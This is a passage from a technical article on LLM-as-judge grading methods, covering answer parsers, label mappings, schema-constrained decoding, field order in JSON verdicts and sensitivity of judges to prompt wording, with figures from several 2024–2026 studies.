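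The models often hedged instead of answering with one word, so the parser looked for typical phrases. The original version had 12 patterns for "no" and 10 for "yes", but the greater breadth of the "no" patterns mattered more. The single word "avoid" counted as a "no", whereas a "yes" could require a specific phrase such as "this is a healthy". The parser also checked for "no" first, so it usually recorded a mixed reply as a "no". An invented example is this verdict on a meal: "A reasonable choice, though people with high blood pressure should avoid the sauce." Most people would read that as a qualified "yes", but the original parser would find "avoid" and record a "no".

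Temkit replaced it with a parser whose patterns for the two answers are equal in number and specificity. The new parser counts the matches for each answer and records no verdict if they tie. When Temkit applied it to the 75,898 stored responses, 1,643 verdicts changed from "no" to "yes". The overall effect went from −0.14 to −0.17 standard deviations, and the effect for the content moderation questions went from −0.07 to −0.12.

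Changing about 2% of the verdicts therefore increased the measured effect by a fifth. Temkit attributes this to the original parser recording too many "no" answers in the fresh conversations, which left less room for a difference when earlier verdicts were added. This is plausible, since the new parser also failed most often on replies in fresh conversations.

The minus sign is confusing, though. By Temkit's formula, a negative value means that verdicts moved away from the earlier answers, but the paper's list of findings describes −0.17 as a pull towards them. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much the parser mattered than of which way judges lean. (The replies that remained unreadable matter more still, as they could put the effect anywhere from −0.32 to −0.03.)

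An evaluator could instead ask another language model to interpret the hedged replies. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares the two approaches on a test in which models must distinguish vulnerable code from its repaired version. Three judges read each model's full analysis, while a parser read only the verdict line. The results were usually almost the same. But one modified model wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of the pairs, even when the judges took its analysis to mean the opposite. The parser marked 0.6% of its pairs correct, and the judges marked 16% to 18% correct. Before choosing a method, the evaluator has to decide whether the analysis or the verdict line counts as the answer.

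### What a label means to the program

A judge's label affects the score only after the program maps it to a number. In Inspect, the standard labels are C (correct), I (incorrect), P (partial) and N (no answer), and the default mapping gives them 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a label outside the mapping, such as "pass", becomes 0. An evaluator whose judge answers "pass" or "fail" would get an accuracy of 0% however good the answers were. Fixing this requires passing a new mapping to the step that combines repeated runs as well as to the accuracy function, because that step converts the labels first.

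Synonyms are only one way to break a mapping. A list of permitted values, either in the schema or in the parser, prevents some of the others:

| Change | Example | Does a permitted-value list prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "pass" instead of "met" | Yes |
| Letter case or stray space | "Not Met" instead of "not met" | Yes, if the parser checks the exact text |
| Added category | "partly met" | Yes, unless the developer has added it to the list |
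| Reversed question | "yes" now means that the answer has errors | No |
| Reversed scale | 1 now means best instead of worst | No |

Even a model trained on a fixed set of labels can return synonyms. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that a trained classifier gave labels outside its list for 100 of 39,172 test examples. Most were plausible, such as "shipping-issue", and a person skimming the output would probably not have noticed them. Models can also add stray characters. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), Biskupski and Kleber asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a JSON verdict of "harmful" or "not_harmful". It sometimes put extra spaces inside the label or the field name, so they had to make their parser more tolerant.

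A safe parser can tolerate differences in case and outer spaces but should reject everything else:

```python
POINTS = {"met": 1.0, "partly met": 0.5, "not met": 0.0}

label = data["verdict"].strip().lower()
score = POINTS[label]
```

The second line removes spaces from both ends of the label and converts it to lower case. The third looks up the label's points, and Python raises an exception if the label isn't in the dictionary. This makes the error visible unless surrounding code catches the exception and substitutes a default. The developer can also generate the schema's list from the same dictionary, with `"enum": list(POINTS)`, so that the two always match.

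When a developer does add a category, someone still has to decide how it counts toward the score. The *Faithfulness* metric in DeepEval, an open-source testing library, measures the share of claims in an answer that are faithful to its sources. By default, it counts ambiguous claims as faithful. An answer with six supported claims, three ambiguous ones and one false one therefore scores 0.9, or 0.6 if the developer turns on `penalize_ambiguous_claims`. With a pass mark of 0.7, the answer passes only if that option is off. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) lets some judges answer "disputed" and reports its accuracy figures twice, once with those verdicts counted as safe and once as unsafe.

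Checking verdicts against a list of allowed labels doesn't catch reversed questions or scales, because the labels are all valid. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes such a fault in an earlier version of its benchmark, which tests whether judges give the same verdict when the instructions change. One prompt template asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "YES" meant that it was wrong, while in the other templates "YES" meant that it was right. The program compared only the words, so it recorded a judge that answered both questions correctly as contradicting itself. Every judge seemed to contradict itself at nearly the same rate. Different models rarely share a weakness so exactly, so the cause had to be the benchmark.

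The program can correct a reversal if the developer records where it occurs. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) includes one prompt deliberately worded as the opposite question, and its program swaps the two labels for that prompt only. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and subtracts the raw score from 6 on reversed items, so 5 becomes 1 and 3 stays the same.

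A correct label can also be attached to the wrong answer. In one experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to the judge in batches of fifty, and the judge returned only 42 verdicts for one batch. Matching verdicts to items by position would have put every label after the first gap on the wrong item, so they rejected the batch and ran it again. A check against a list of permitted values would have accepted all 42 labels. If the judge has to return each item's identifier with its verdict, the program can identify the eight missing items.

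## Whether enforcing a schema changes the answer

Ayyagari and Nadaf both enforced a schema to make their judges' verdicts parseable, and it worked. But the schema constrains the judge's output as it is generated, so it may change the verdict as well as its format.

Under schema-constrained decoding, software repeats the same three steps before every token:

1. It works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
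2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

The model's next token then comes from the new probabilities. At many positions only one token survives, such as the colon after a field name, and the software in effect writes it. If the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), the new probability *q*(*t*) is:

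*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *α* if the schema permits *t*, and 0 if it doesn't

Here *α* is the sum of *p* over the permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call it the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. The constraint changes almost nothing when *α* is close to 1, but when *α* is small, the software discards most of what the model would otherwise have written.

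### A definite verdict from a doubtful judge

Suppose a judge has reached the verdict field and would most likely write "cannot tell". For simplicity, treat each label as a single token.

| Label | Judge's own probability | If the schema permits only the last two | If the schema permits all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot tell | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| incorrect | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| correct | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

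The two permitted labels have a combined probability of 0.30, so enforcing the schema raises the probability of "incorrect" from 0.18 to 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60. At temperature zero, the judge writes "incorrect" every time. At a temperature of 1, it writes "correct" in two runs out of five. Either way, the JSON contains a definite verdict and doesn't record the 0.70 probability that fell outside the two labels. If the schema also permits "cannot tell", the judge usually writes that, and the program can send the item to a person or count it separately.

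Enforcing a schema can change the answer in a less obvious way when labels take several tokens. Suppose the schema permits only "met" and "not met", and the judge's own probabilities are 0.50 for "not sure", 0.40 for "met" and 0.10 for "not met". The judge gives "met" four times the probability of "not met", but the software checks one token at a time. The first token "not" has a probability of 0.60, because two of the labels begin with it, and the schema allows it. After that, the only permitted continuation is "met". The judge therefore returns "not met" 60% of the time, and always at temperature zero. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this kind of masking as myopic. Some methods try to correct for it, but an exact correction takes too much computation to be practical. A simple precaution is to choose labels that don't share a first token with a likely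 expression of doubt.

A judge that is allowed to answer "cannot tell" may still not use that option. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges factual claims with evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. The prompt explained the conflicting label in detail, demonstrated it three times, and told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, a panel of three judges voting by majority still returned "supported" or "refuted" for 28 (18.7%). Four newer judges, tested one at a time, did so for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims.

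One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. When Xu asked two of the newer judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had just ignored it. A third label can't help much if the doubt never reaches the verdict field. (Xu concedes that nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.)

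Judges seem more likely to abstain when a criterion doesn't apply. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most of the language-model judges' abstentions were on one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those were on a single criterion, recovery from errors, which presumably makes little sense for a conversation without errors. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) traces some abstentions to the prompt rather than to doubt, as its title indicates.

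### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

A public dispute arose in 2024 over whether format limits make a model's answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered in prose, in prose that a second step converted to a format, in a format that the prompt requested, or in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues averaged results over nine prompt wordings and used a Claude model to extract the final answers, so that the results wouldn't depend on whether a rigid parser could read them.

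On the reasoning tasks, prose usually did best and JSON mode worst. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.0% of the maths problems right in prose, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, and 49.3% when it specified them. Only about 0.1% of its JSON answers were unreadable, so formatting errors don't explain the drop. They may well explain Claude 3 Haiku's larger drop, from 86.5% to 23.4%, because the paper reports that 60% of that model's JSON maths answers failed to parse.

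On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode was competitive with prose and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly with JSON mode when choosing among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that a short list of permitted answers leaves the model fewer ways to choose wrongly.

They also tested GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema. It scored 91.7% on maths against 94.6% in prose, 81.8% against 82.9% on the swaps, and 86.1% against 83.1% on the last letters. These differences are far smaller than the earlier ones, and on the last letters the model scored higher with the schema.

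.txt, the company behind Outlines, an open library for schema-constrained decoding, published a rebuttal. It had a commercial interest in the answer because its generation engine is built around enforced schemas, as it explains in *How JSON Schema makes LLM output reliable* (JSON Schema, 2025). Its strongest complaint was about the prompts. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt went through the stored data for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and found a JSON-mode prompt that included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Scores also depended on the extraction method. One stored set of prose answers scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the Claude extractor and 61% with a more tolerant pattern.

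Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. The model scored 78% with the enforced schema and 77% without it on maths, 77% against 73% on the last letters, and 44% against 41% on the swaps. These results support the criticism of the prompts better than they support the article's claim that enforcement improves performance. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so the four-point difference is six answers.

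The comparison was also narrower than it seemed. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's "unstructured" prompts had also asked for JSON on two of the tasks, so those comparisons tested enforcement but not whether the model would have done better in prose. Castillo rewrote the baseline and got similar results for Llama, but not for GPT-4o mini. That model scored about the same with prose and enforced JSON on two tasks, but on the swaps it scored 95.1% with prose and 89.8% with enforced JSON when the prompt had no examples, and 92.7% and 65.9% when it had three.

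### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

Switching from a prose answer to an enforced JSON answer changes both the prompt and the decoding. Several studies in 2026 separated the effects of these two changes.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 200 GSM8K problems with no format, with JSON requested in the prompt, and with JSON enforced during generation, using five random seeds for each. Requesting JSON raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 5.7 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with only requesting JSON, enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.4 for gpt-oss and 25.3 for Llama, which fell from 80.5% to 55.2% on the same problems with the same schema. Verma treats the gpt-oss figure as noisy and concludes that the decoder causes the damage and that the amount depends heavily on the model.

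In the first attempt at this experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% without any format, although it normally gets about 92% of these problems right. Verma had left on its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the token limit cut off most of the answers. Someone less familiar with the model's usual score might have published the result as an effect of format.

Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested six open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in JSON and three other formats. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt just asked for the format. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted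 outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was lower than for prose answers with or without it.

Reddy and colleagues also measured the two steps separately, on 500 competition maths problems with six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their result resembles Verma's. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

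### Letting the model reason first

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement can't do harm if everything else stays the same. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and only the answer remains. If the schema permits the correct answer *y*, its probability under enforcement is:

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / (*α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₙ)

Each *α* is the feasible mass at one token of the correct answer. No *α* can exceed 1, so dividing the answer's probability by their product cannot lower it. In the first judge example, if the right verdict was "incorrect", enforcement raised its probability from 0.18 to 0.60.

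The proof has two limits that matter for grading. It does not hold when the schema excludes the right answer, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If the right verdict was "cannot tell", its probability went from 0.70 to zero. The proof also counts only correct answers, so an abstention scores no better than a mistake. If the criterion was met in the second example, the probability of the right verdict stays at 0.40, which is consistent with the proof, but the probability of the wrong one rises from 0.10 to 0.60. This is worse for an evaluator who would have sent a "not sure" to a person.

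In the experiments, models first reasoned in prose, and a second call turned the result into JSON. With identical reasoning, enforcing the schema improved accuracy on the last-letter task by 1.1 to 2.7 points across six Qwen models. These schemas also limited the content of the answer, for example to exactly four letters. Across the two versions of the last-letter task, limiting the content gave gains of up to 17.4 points, and these were more consistent than the gains from enforcing the format alone. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so part of the overall improvement came from the parser reading more answers successfully.

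Reddy and colleagues propose much the same remedy. The model writes a free draft, then produces the constrained JSON with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 39.0% with this method and 15.2% with enforcement alone. Across six models and four datasets, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. They favour the explanation that the draft makes the schema's tokens more probable, but the draft also gives the model space to work through the problem. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a single-call version, in which masking starts only after the model produces a particular trigger token.

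### Why the measurements disagree

The four sets of results look contradictory side by side. The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Study | Task | Effect of asking for the format | Further effect of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | School maths, three models | −3.4 to +5.7 | −25.3 to −1.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | Maths, science and logic, six open models | −3.9 on average | −1.6 on average |
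| Reddy and colleagues | Competition maths, six models | −5.2 to −0.2 | −27.6 to −9.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Last letters after free reasoning, six models | +2.7 to +6.6 | +1.1 to +2.7 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much room the schemas leave for reasoning. Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the equation 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and a schema whose only field is the answer. The constrained model returned 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, an intermediate step. With a draft it returned 14, which is correct. If the schema in their larger test was equally bare, enforcing it removed the working along with the invalid tokens, so a large loss would be expected. The schemas in Lee and colleagues' study had a field for reasoning, and the loss from enforcement was much smaller. Even so, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the prose versions,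 and correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most.

Models also differ in how well they handle the format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the average scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did not fall when the provider enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but enforcing XML lowered its maths score by 59 points. It filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its structured-output training focused on JSON. That would fit the formula, since if a model is already likely to begin with a brace, the feasible mass at that position is near 1 and the constraint changes little. Tokenization can matter for the same reason, because two models may split a label into tokens at different places, and a schema that misdirects one at the first token may not affect the other.

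Asking for JSON can help or hurt the same model, depending on the task and the prompt. Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points when Verma asked for JSON on school maths, but lost about 9 when Lee and colleagues asked for it on competition maths. Some reported effects may not be caused by the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no influence of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

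Enforcement helps more when a model often breaks the format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without enforcement, four of the models broke the schema on one to three tasks each. Enforcement brought all five to 100% validity and also corrected some values. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and forcing them to write numbers raised their content score on that task from zero to full marks.

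Other errors remained even when the schema was enforced. One task required two actions, a web search and an email, but its schema accepted a list with only one. The smallest model left out the email with or without enforcement. Another model included both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scoring checked only that the field was present. Chavan's percentages are rough because they come from 14 tasks, each run once, but these examples don't depend on them.

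### What is known about judges

None of these tasks is grading. Picking one of a few labels is much like the classification tasks on which Tam and colleagues found no general loss. Checking a long proof also requires reasoning, so the results for maths may be a better guide there. There seems to be no published experiment that has the same judges grade the same answers with and without an enforced schema and compares both sets of verdicts with known grades.

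Ayyagari's switch from free text to an enforced schema comes close to addressing this question, but Ayyagari presents it as a requirement for measurement, not as a finding about quality. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten models as judges while varying the prompt, the rating scale and the amount of reasoning. They note that the effects of output format may extend to judges, but every judge in their study returned JSON.

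The closest thing to a test is a side experiment in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026). In 5,760 trials, eight models made approve-or-deny decisions in nine scenarios, half in free text and half with a JSON schema. An emotional narrative shifted the decisions by −0.8% in free text and −0.5% with the schema, so the format made practically no difference, though each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Deciding whether a case satisfies a rule is similar to deciding whether an answer meets a criterion, but the experiment shows only that the schema didn't change the models' sensitivity to emotional stories, not whether it affected the accuracy of their decisions. Oddly, the parser could read every free-text decision but only 96% of the JSON ones.

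There is better evidence that the choice of permitted values affects a judge's verdicts, even if nothing enforces them. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in five ways, including accept/reject, a scale from 1 to 5 and a scale from 0 to 100. The choice of format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often two answers tied, and the choice of judge for 0.4%. This is partly arithmetic, because with only two labels at least half of all random pairs must tie. But the judges used at most 37 of the 101 values on the longest scale, mostly multiples of five, and it distinguished answers only about as well as 7 to 12 equally used levels would.

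Each prompt in that study had about four candidate answers. With accept/reject verdicts, two or more answers tied for the top score in 77% to 78% of prompts, so a program using those verdicts to pick the best answer would have had to choose at random among the tied ones.

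## Asking for the score before the explanation

The order of the fields in a schema can affect the verdict too. A language model normally writes from left to right, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the schema lists the score first, the judge has to choose a score before it has written any explanation. These two schemas have the same fields in a different order:

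```text
Score first                              Explanation first

"properties": {                          "properties": {
  "score": {"type": "integer"},            "explanation": {"type": "string"},
  "explanation": {"type": "string"}        "score": {"type": "integer"}
}                                        }
```

Let *x* be the prompt, including the answer to be graded, *s* the score and *e* the explanation. The judge generates them with these probabilities, where the bar means "given":

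- Score first: *p*(*s* | *x*), then *p*(*e* | *x*, *s*)
- Explanation first: *p*(*e* | *x*), then *p*(*s* | *x*, *e*)

If the model gives the score first, the explanation can justify the score but can't change it. If the explanation comes first, the score can draw on it, as *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) points out. That helps when the explanation is right, but a mistake in the explanation can also make the score less accurate.

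A parser that looks up fields by name accepts either order, so nothing in the pipeline reveals a bad one. In *Structured outputs create false confidence*, a Hacker News discussion started by gmays (2025), one developer described a program that asked for a value and then the reasoning. In the developer's simplified example, the model gave 67 as the value of 17 × 4 + 1 and then correctly worked out 69 in the reasoning field. This mismatch happened only occasionally and took hours to trace, and swapping the two fields fixed it.

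Tam and colleagues found the same problem on the last-letter task, where every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered without working through the problem. They blame this order for much of the drop in JSON mode's reasoning scores. GPT-4o mini scored 76.0% on the same task in JSON mode, about ten points lower than with an enforced schema. An enforced schema can control the order of the fields, which may explain part of that difference.

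### Six rounds with one judge

The judge that Wahi used to rate code gave scores that were too high. One library contained login details for live systems and silently discarded every error, yet the judge gave it 4 out of 5 and described the library's error handling as defensive. Over six rounds, Wahi tried to bring the judge's scores closer to the reference scores for 54 repositories. Four rounds changed the rubric or added checking instructions. The last round kept the rubric unchanged and moved the explanation ahead of the score.

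| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for similar leaks in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

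Rewriting the rubric did not improve the results, but reversing the order of the fields raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% and cut the mean error from 0.72 to 0.57. If each repository had one whole-number score, which fits all the figures, the total error across the 54 repositories fell from 39 points to 31.

Wahi's explanation is that a judge can ignore an instruction in a rubric but can't write the score first if the schema puts it last. The round 4 result may have a similar cause. If the judge still wrote its score before verifying, the verification came too late to affect the score.

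### How much five repositories can prove

The improvement is five repositories, from 23 matches to 28, measured from the worst of the earlier rounds. The gain over the original rubric is only three repositories, so part of the improvement may be a recovery from an unlucky fifth round.

This evidence is weak. Suppose the order has no effect, so that any repository whose result changes is equally likely to become a match or stop being one. In the most favourable case for Wahi, exactly five repositories changed and all five became matches. The probability that five changes all go the same way, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If some matches were lost and others made up for them, the evidence is weaker still. For the gain of three over the first round, the best case is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Neither figure meets the usual 5% threshold, and Wahi doesn't claim statistical significance.

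In Wahi's favour, rerunning an unchanged test suite usually changed the result by at most one case. If that holds for the code suite, random variation between runs is unlikely to account for all five matches. But it doesn't show the same change would help on 54 other repositories.

Another difficulty is that a calibrated model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Wahi reports that the final prompt matched the human scores on 80% of a 15-repository subset. If those are the 15 that the engineers scored, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The 80% is probably too high because Wahi tuned the prompt on those repositories, and the 41% measures agreement with another model, so neither figure shows how often the judge would agree with engineers on new code. Wahi thinks the most valuable next step is to repeat the experiment with another family of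 models.

### Other tests of explanations and their order

*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), an earlier study, supports Wahi's result. It had models rate conversations either before or after writing an analysis. Writing the analysis first gave better results on 85% of the evaluation metrics. When the rating came first, it didn't always agree with the reasons that followed.

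A larger and more recent test mostly had the opposite result. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had two judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion of a rubric. The judges gave an explanation and then a verdict, a verdict and then an explanation, or only a verdict. The researchers treated the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct grade. Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings.

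They also trained other models on the verdicts. Those trained on verdict-first grades scored highest, or tied for highest, in 12 of 16 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then base its verdict on it. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a study of security analysis for mobile networks, keeps written reasoning out of its judge's output so that the reasoning can't influence the scores.

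In Zhang and colleagues' test, the explanation also supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. An explanation written to justify a verdict will tend to agree with it even if the verdict is wrong, so this agreement isn't evidence of better grading.

The two results may be compatible. In Zhang and colleagues' study, judges that gave the verdict first accepted more answers that met a criterion, but also more that didn't. Writing the explanation first therefore made them stricter. Wahi's judge was too generous, so becoming stricter would have brought it closer to the reference scores. The same change could make an already strict judge worse.

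Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether written reasoning before the score helps at all. They had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5, either directly or after writing feedback. They then averaged five scores for each answer and calculated the correlation with human scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Information given to the judge | Score only | Reasoning, then score |
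|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Scoring criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning made almost no difference when the criteria described the score levels. It helped most when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer, presumably because the judge then had to work out what a good answer should contain. A score written before its explanation is much like a score written alone, since the explanation can't influence it. These results therefore suggest that putting the explanation first would help little if the judge has a well-written rubric.

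However, correlation doesn't detect a constant bias. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would still have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, but it would have no exact matches and a mean error of 1. If putting the explanation first mainly makes a judge less generous, Wahi's measures would improve, but the correlation might not. An evaluator can easily test this by running both orders on the same human-graded answers and comparing the average scores as well as the agreement.

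### Judges that reason before the JSON begins

Many current models reason at length before writing the visible reply. The score can draw on that reasoning even if it is the first field in the JSON, so field order should matter less. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that using a reasoning model solves the problem.

The evidence for this is limited. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, verdict-first grades gave the best or tied-best result in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' training comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, they did so in only four of eight, with no clear winner among the three formats. But gpt-oss-20b is also much larger, so either its size or its reasoning could explain the result. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) omits the analysis field for reasoning models, leaving only the score. That is a reasonable choice if nobody needs to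 read an explanation, but the paper doesn't test the order of the fields.

The distinction matters for prompts like one in *BoRP* (2026). That prompt tells the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output puts the score first. A reasoning model can follow those steps in order before it replies. Other models have nowhere to write the rationale before the score, so the score can't depend on it.

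Putting the explanation first is still the safer default. Developers can turn reasoning off or severely limit it, as Ayyagari did in the pilot, and someone may later use the same schema with a different judge. If the evaluator wants an explanation anyway, putting it first adds no cost. The evaluator should ask for a short explanation, because Anthropic warns that requesting the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning in a field may cause a refusal, which would leave the item without a verdict.

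### Services that change the order

Listing the explanation first works only if the provider keeps the fields in that order. According to OpenAI's current guide, the output follows the order of the keys in the schema. Anthropic also keeps the schema's order, but puts all required fields before optional ones. A developer who lists an optional explanation before a required score will get the score first. Anthropic advises making every field required if the order matters. OpenAI's service requires this anyway.

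Google's Gemini API used to sort the fields alphabetically by default, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* A judge with the fields "explanation" and "score" would have worked as intended, with the explanation first, but in the boiling-water example, sorting would have put the verdict, "criteria_met", before "explanation".

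In *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema*, a developer reported that Gemini ignored the schema's order for the fields "rationale" and "choice". Users in another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, got around the sorting by prefixing field names with letters, as in "a_reasoning". Google had a setting for the order, but according to a 2025 report, *Structured outputs propertyOrdering field not respected when using the OpenAI compatible API*, it had no effect when developers used Gemini through the OpenAI-compatible interface, and the fields seemed to come back in random order.

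Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (November 2025) announced that the API now preserves the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models, including through that interface. Older grading results may come from schemas that the service rearranged. A similar fault can occur before the request reaches the model. In *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a user reported that OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts sometimes rearranged a schema when saving it. The model then followed the rearranged version.

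A fixed order doesn't suit every kind of model. Diffusion language models can fill in later parts of the output before earlier ones. *DConstrain* (2026) tested two of them on 2,495 function-calling tasks. Allowing the fields in any order raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6% for one model and from 37.3% to 81.6% for the other, and every output was still valid. These tasks weren't grading, and the reason for putting the explanation before the score doesn't directly apply to models that can write out of order.

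For an ordinary judge, a program can check the order of the fields in each response. Python's JSON parser keeps them in the order in which they appear in the text, so two extra lines are enough:

```python
data = json.loads(output)
if list(data) != ["explanation", "criteria_met"]:
    raise ValueError("Unexpected fields or field order")
```

With Gemini's old alphabetical sorting, this check would have stopped the run at the first verdict.

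## The same grading question in different words

Evaluators often reword a judge's instructions, perhaps to shorten a prompt or to adapt one from another project. If the new wording means the same thing, the verdicts should stay the same. JudgeSense, the Bellibatlu et al. benchmark whose first version misread reversed labels, tests whether they do.

The current version has 880 items with human labels. Judges decide whether a statement is factually correct (250 items), rate the coherence of a text from 1 to 5 (250), choose the more relevant of two passages for a search (250), or choose the better of two chatbot answers (130). The judge sees each item under two instructions that differ only in wording. One of the factuality pairs is:

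- "Fact-check the statement below. Reply YES (correct) or NO (incorrect)."
- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."

Each task has five such templates, and each item gets two. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from companies including Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, but none from OpenAI.

### Subtracting the judge's own noise

A count of changed verdicts includes some that would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. In the safety-policy test by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded, but it also changed 6.8% when the prompt was identical. The rate for rewordings with the same meaning was on average 1.1 percentage points higher than for identical prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

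JudgeSense therefore repeats each prompt and calculates:

wording effect = agreement across wordings − agreement on an exact repeat

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 79.2% of the texts, and the same rating on an exact repeat for 99.8%. The wording effect is 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206, a drop of about 21 percentage points in agreement, and noise explains almost none of it.

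The subtraction has a drawback with noisy judges. Suppose that for one item the judge gives verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ under the first wording and *q*ₖ under the second. The two wordings agree with probability Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ, and exact repeats agree with an average probability of ½(Σ *p*ₖ² + Σ *q*ₖ²). The difference is:

wording effect = −½ Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

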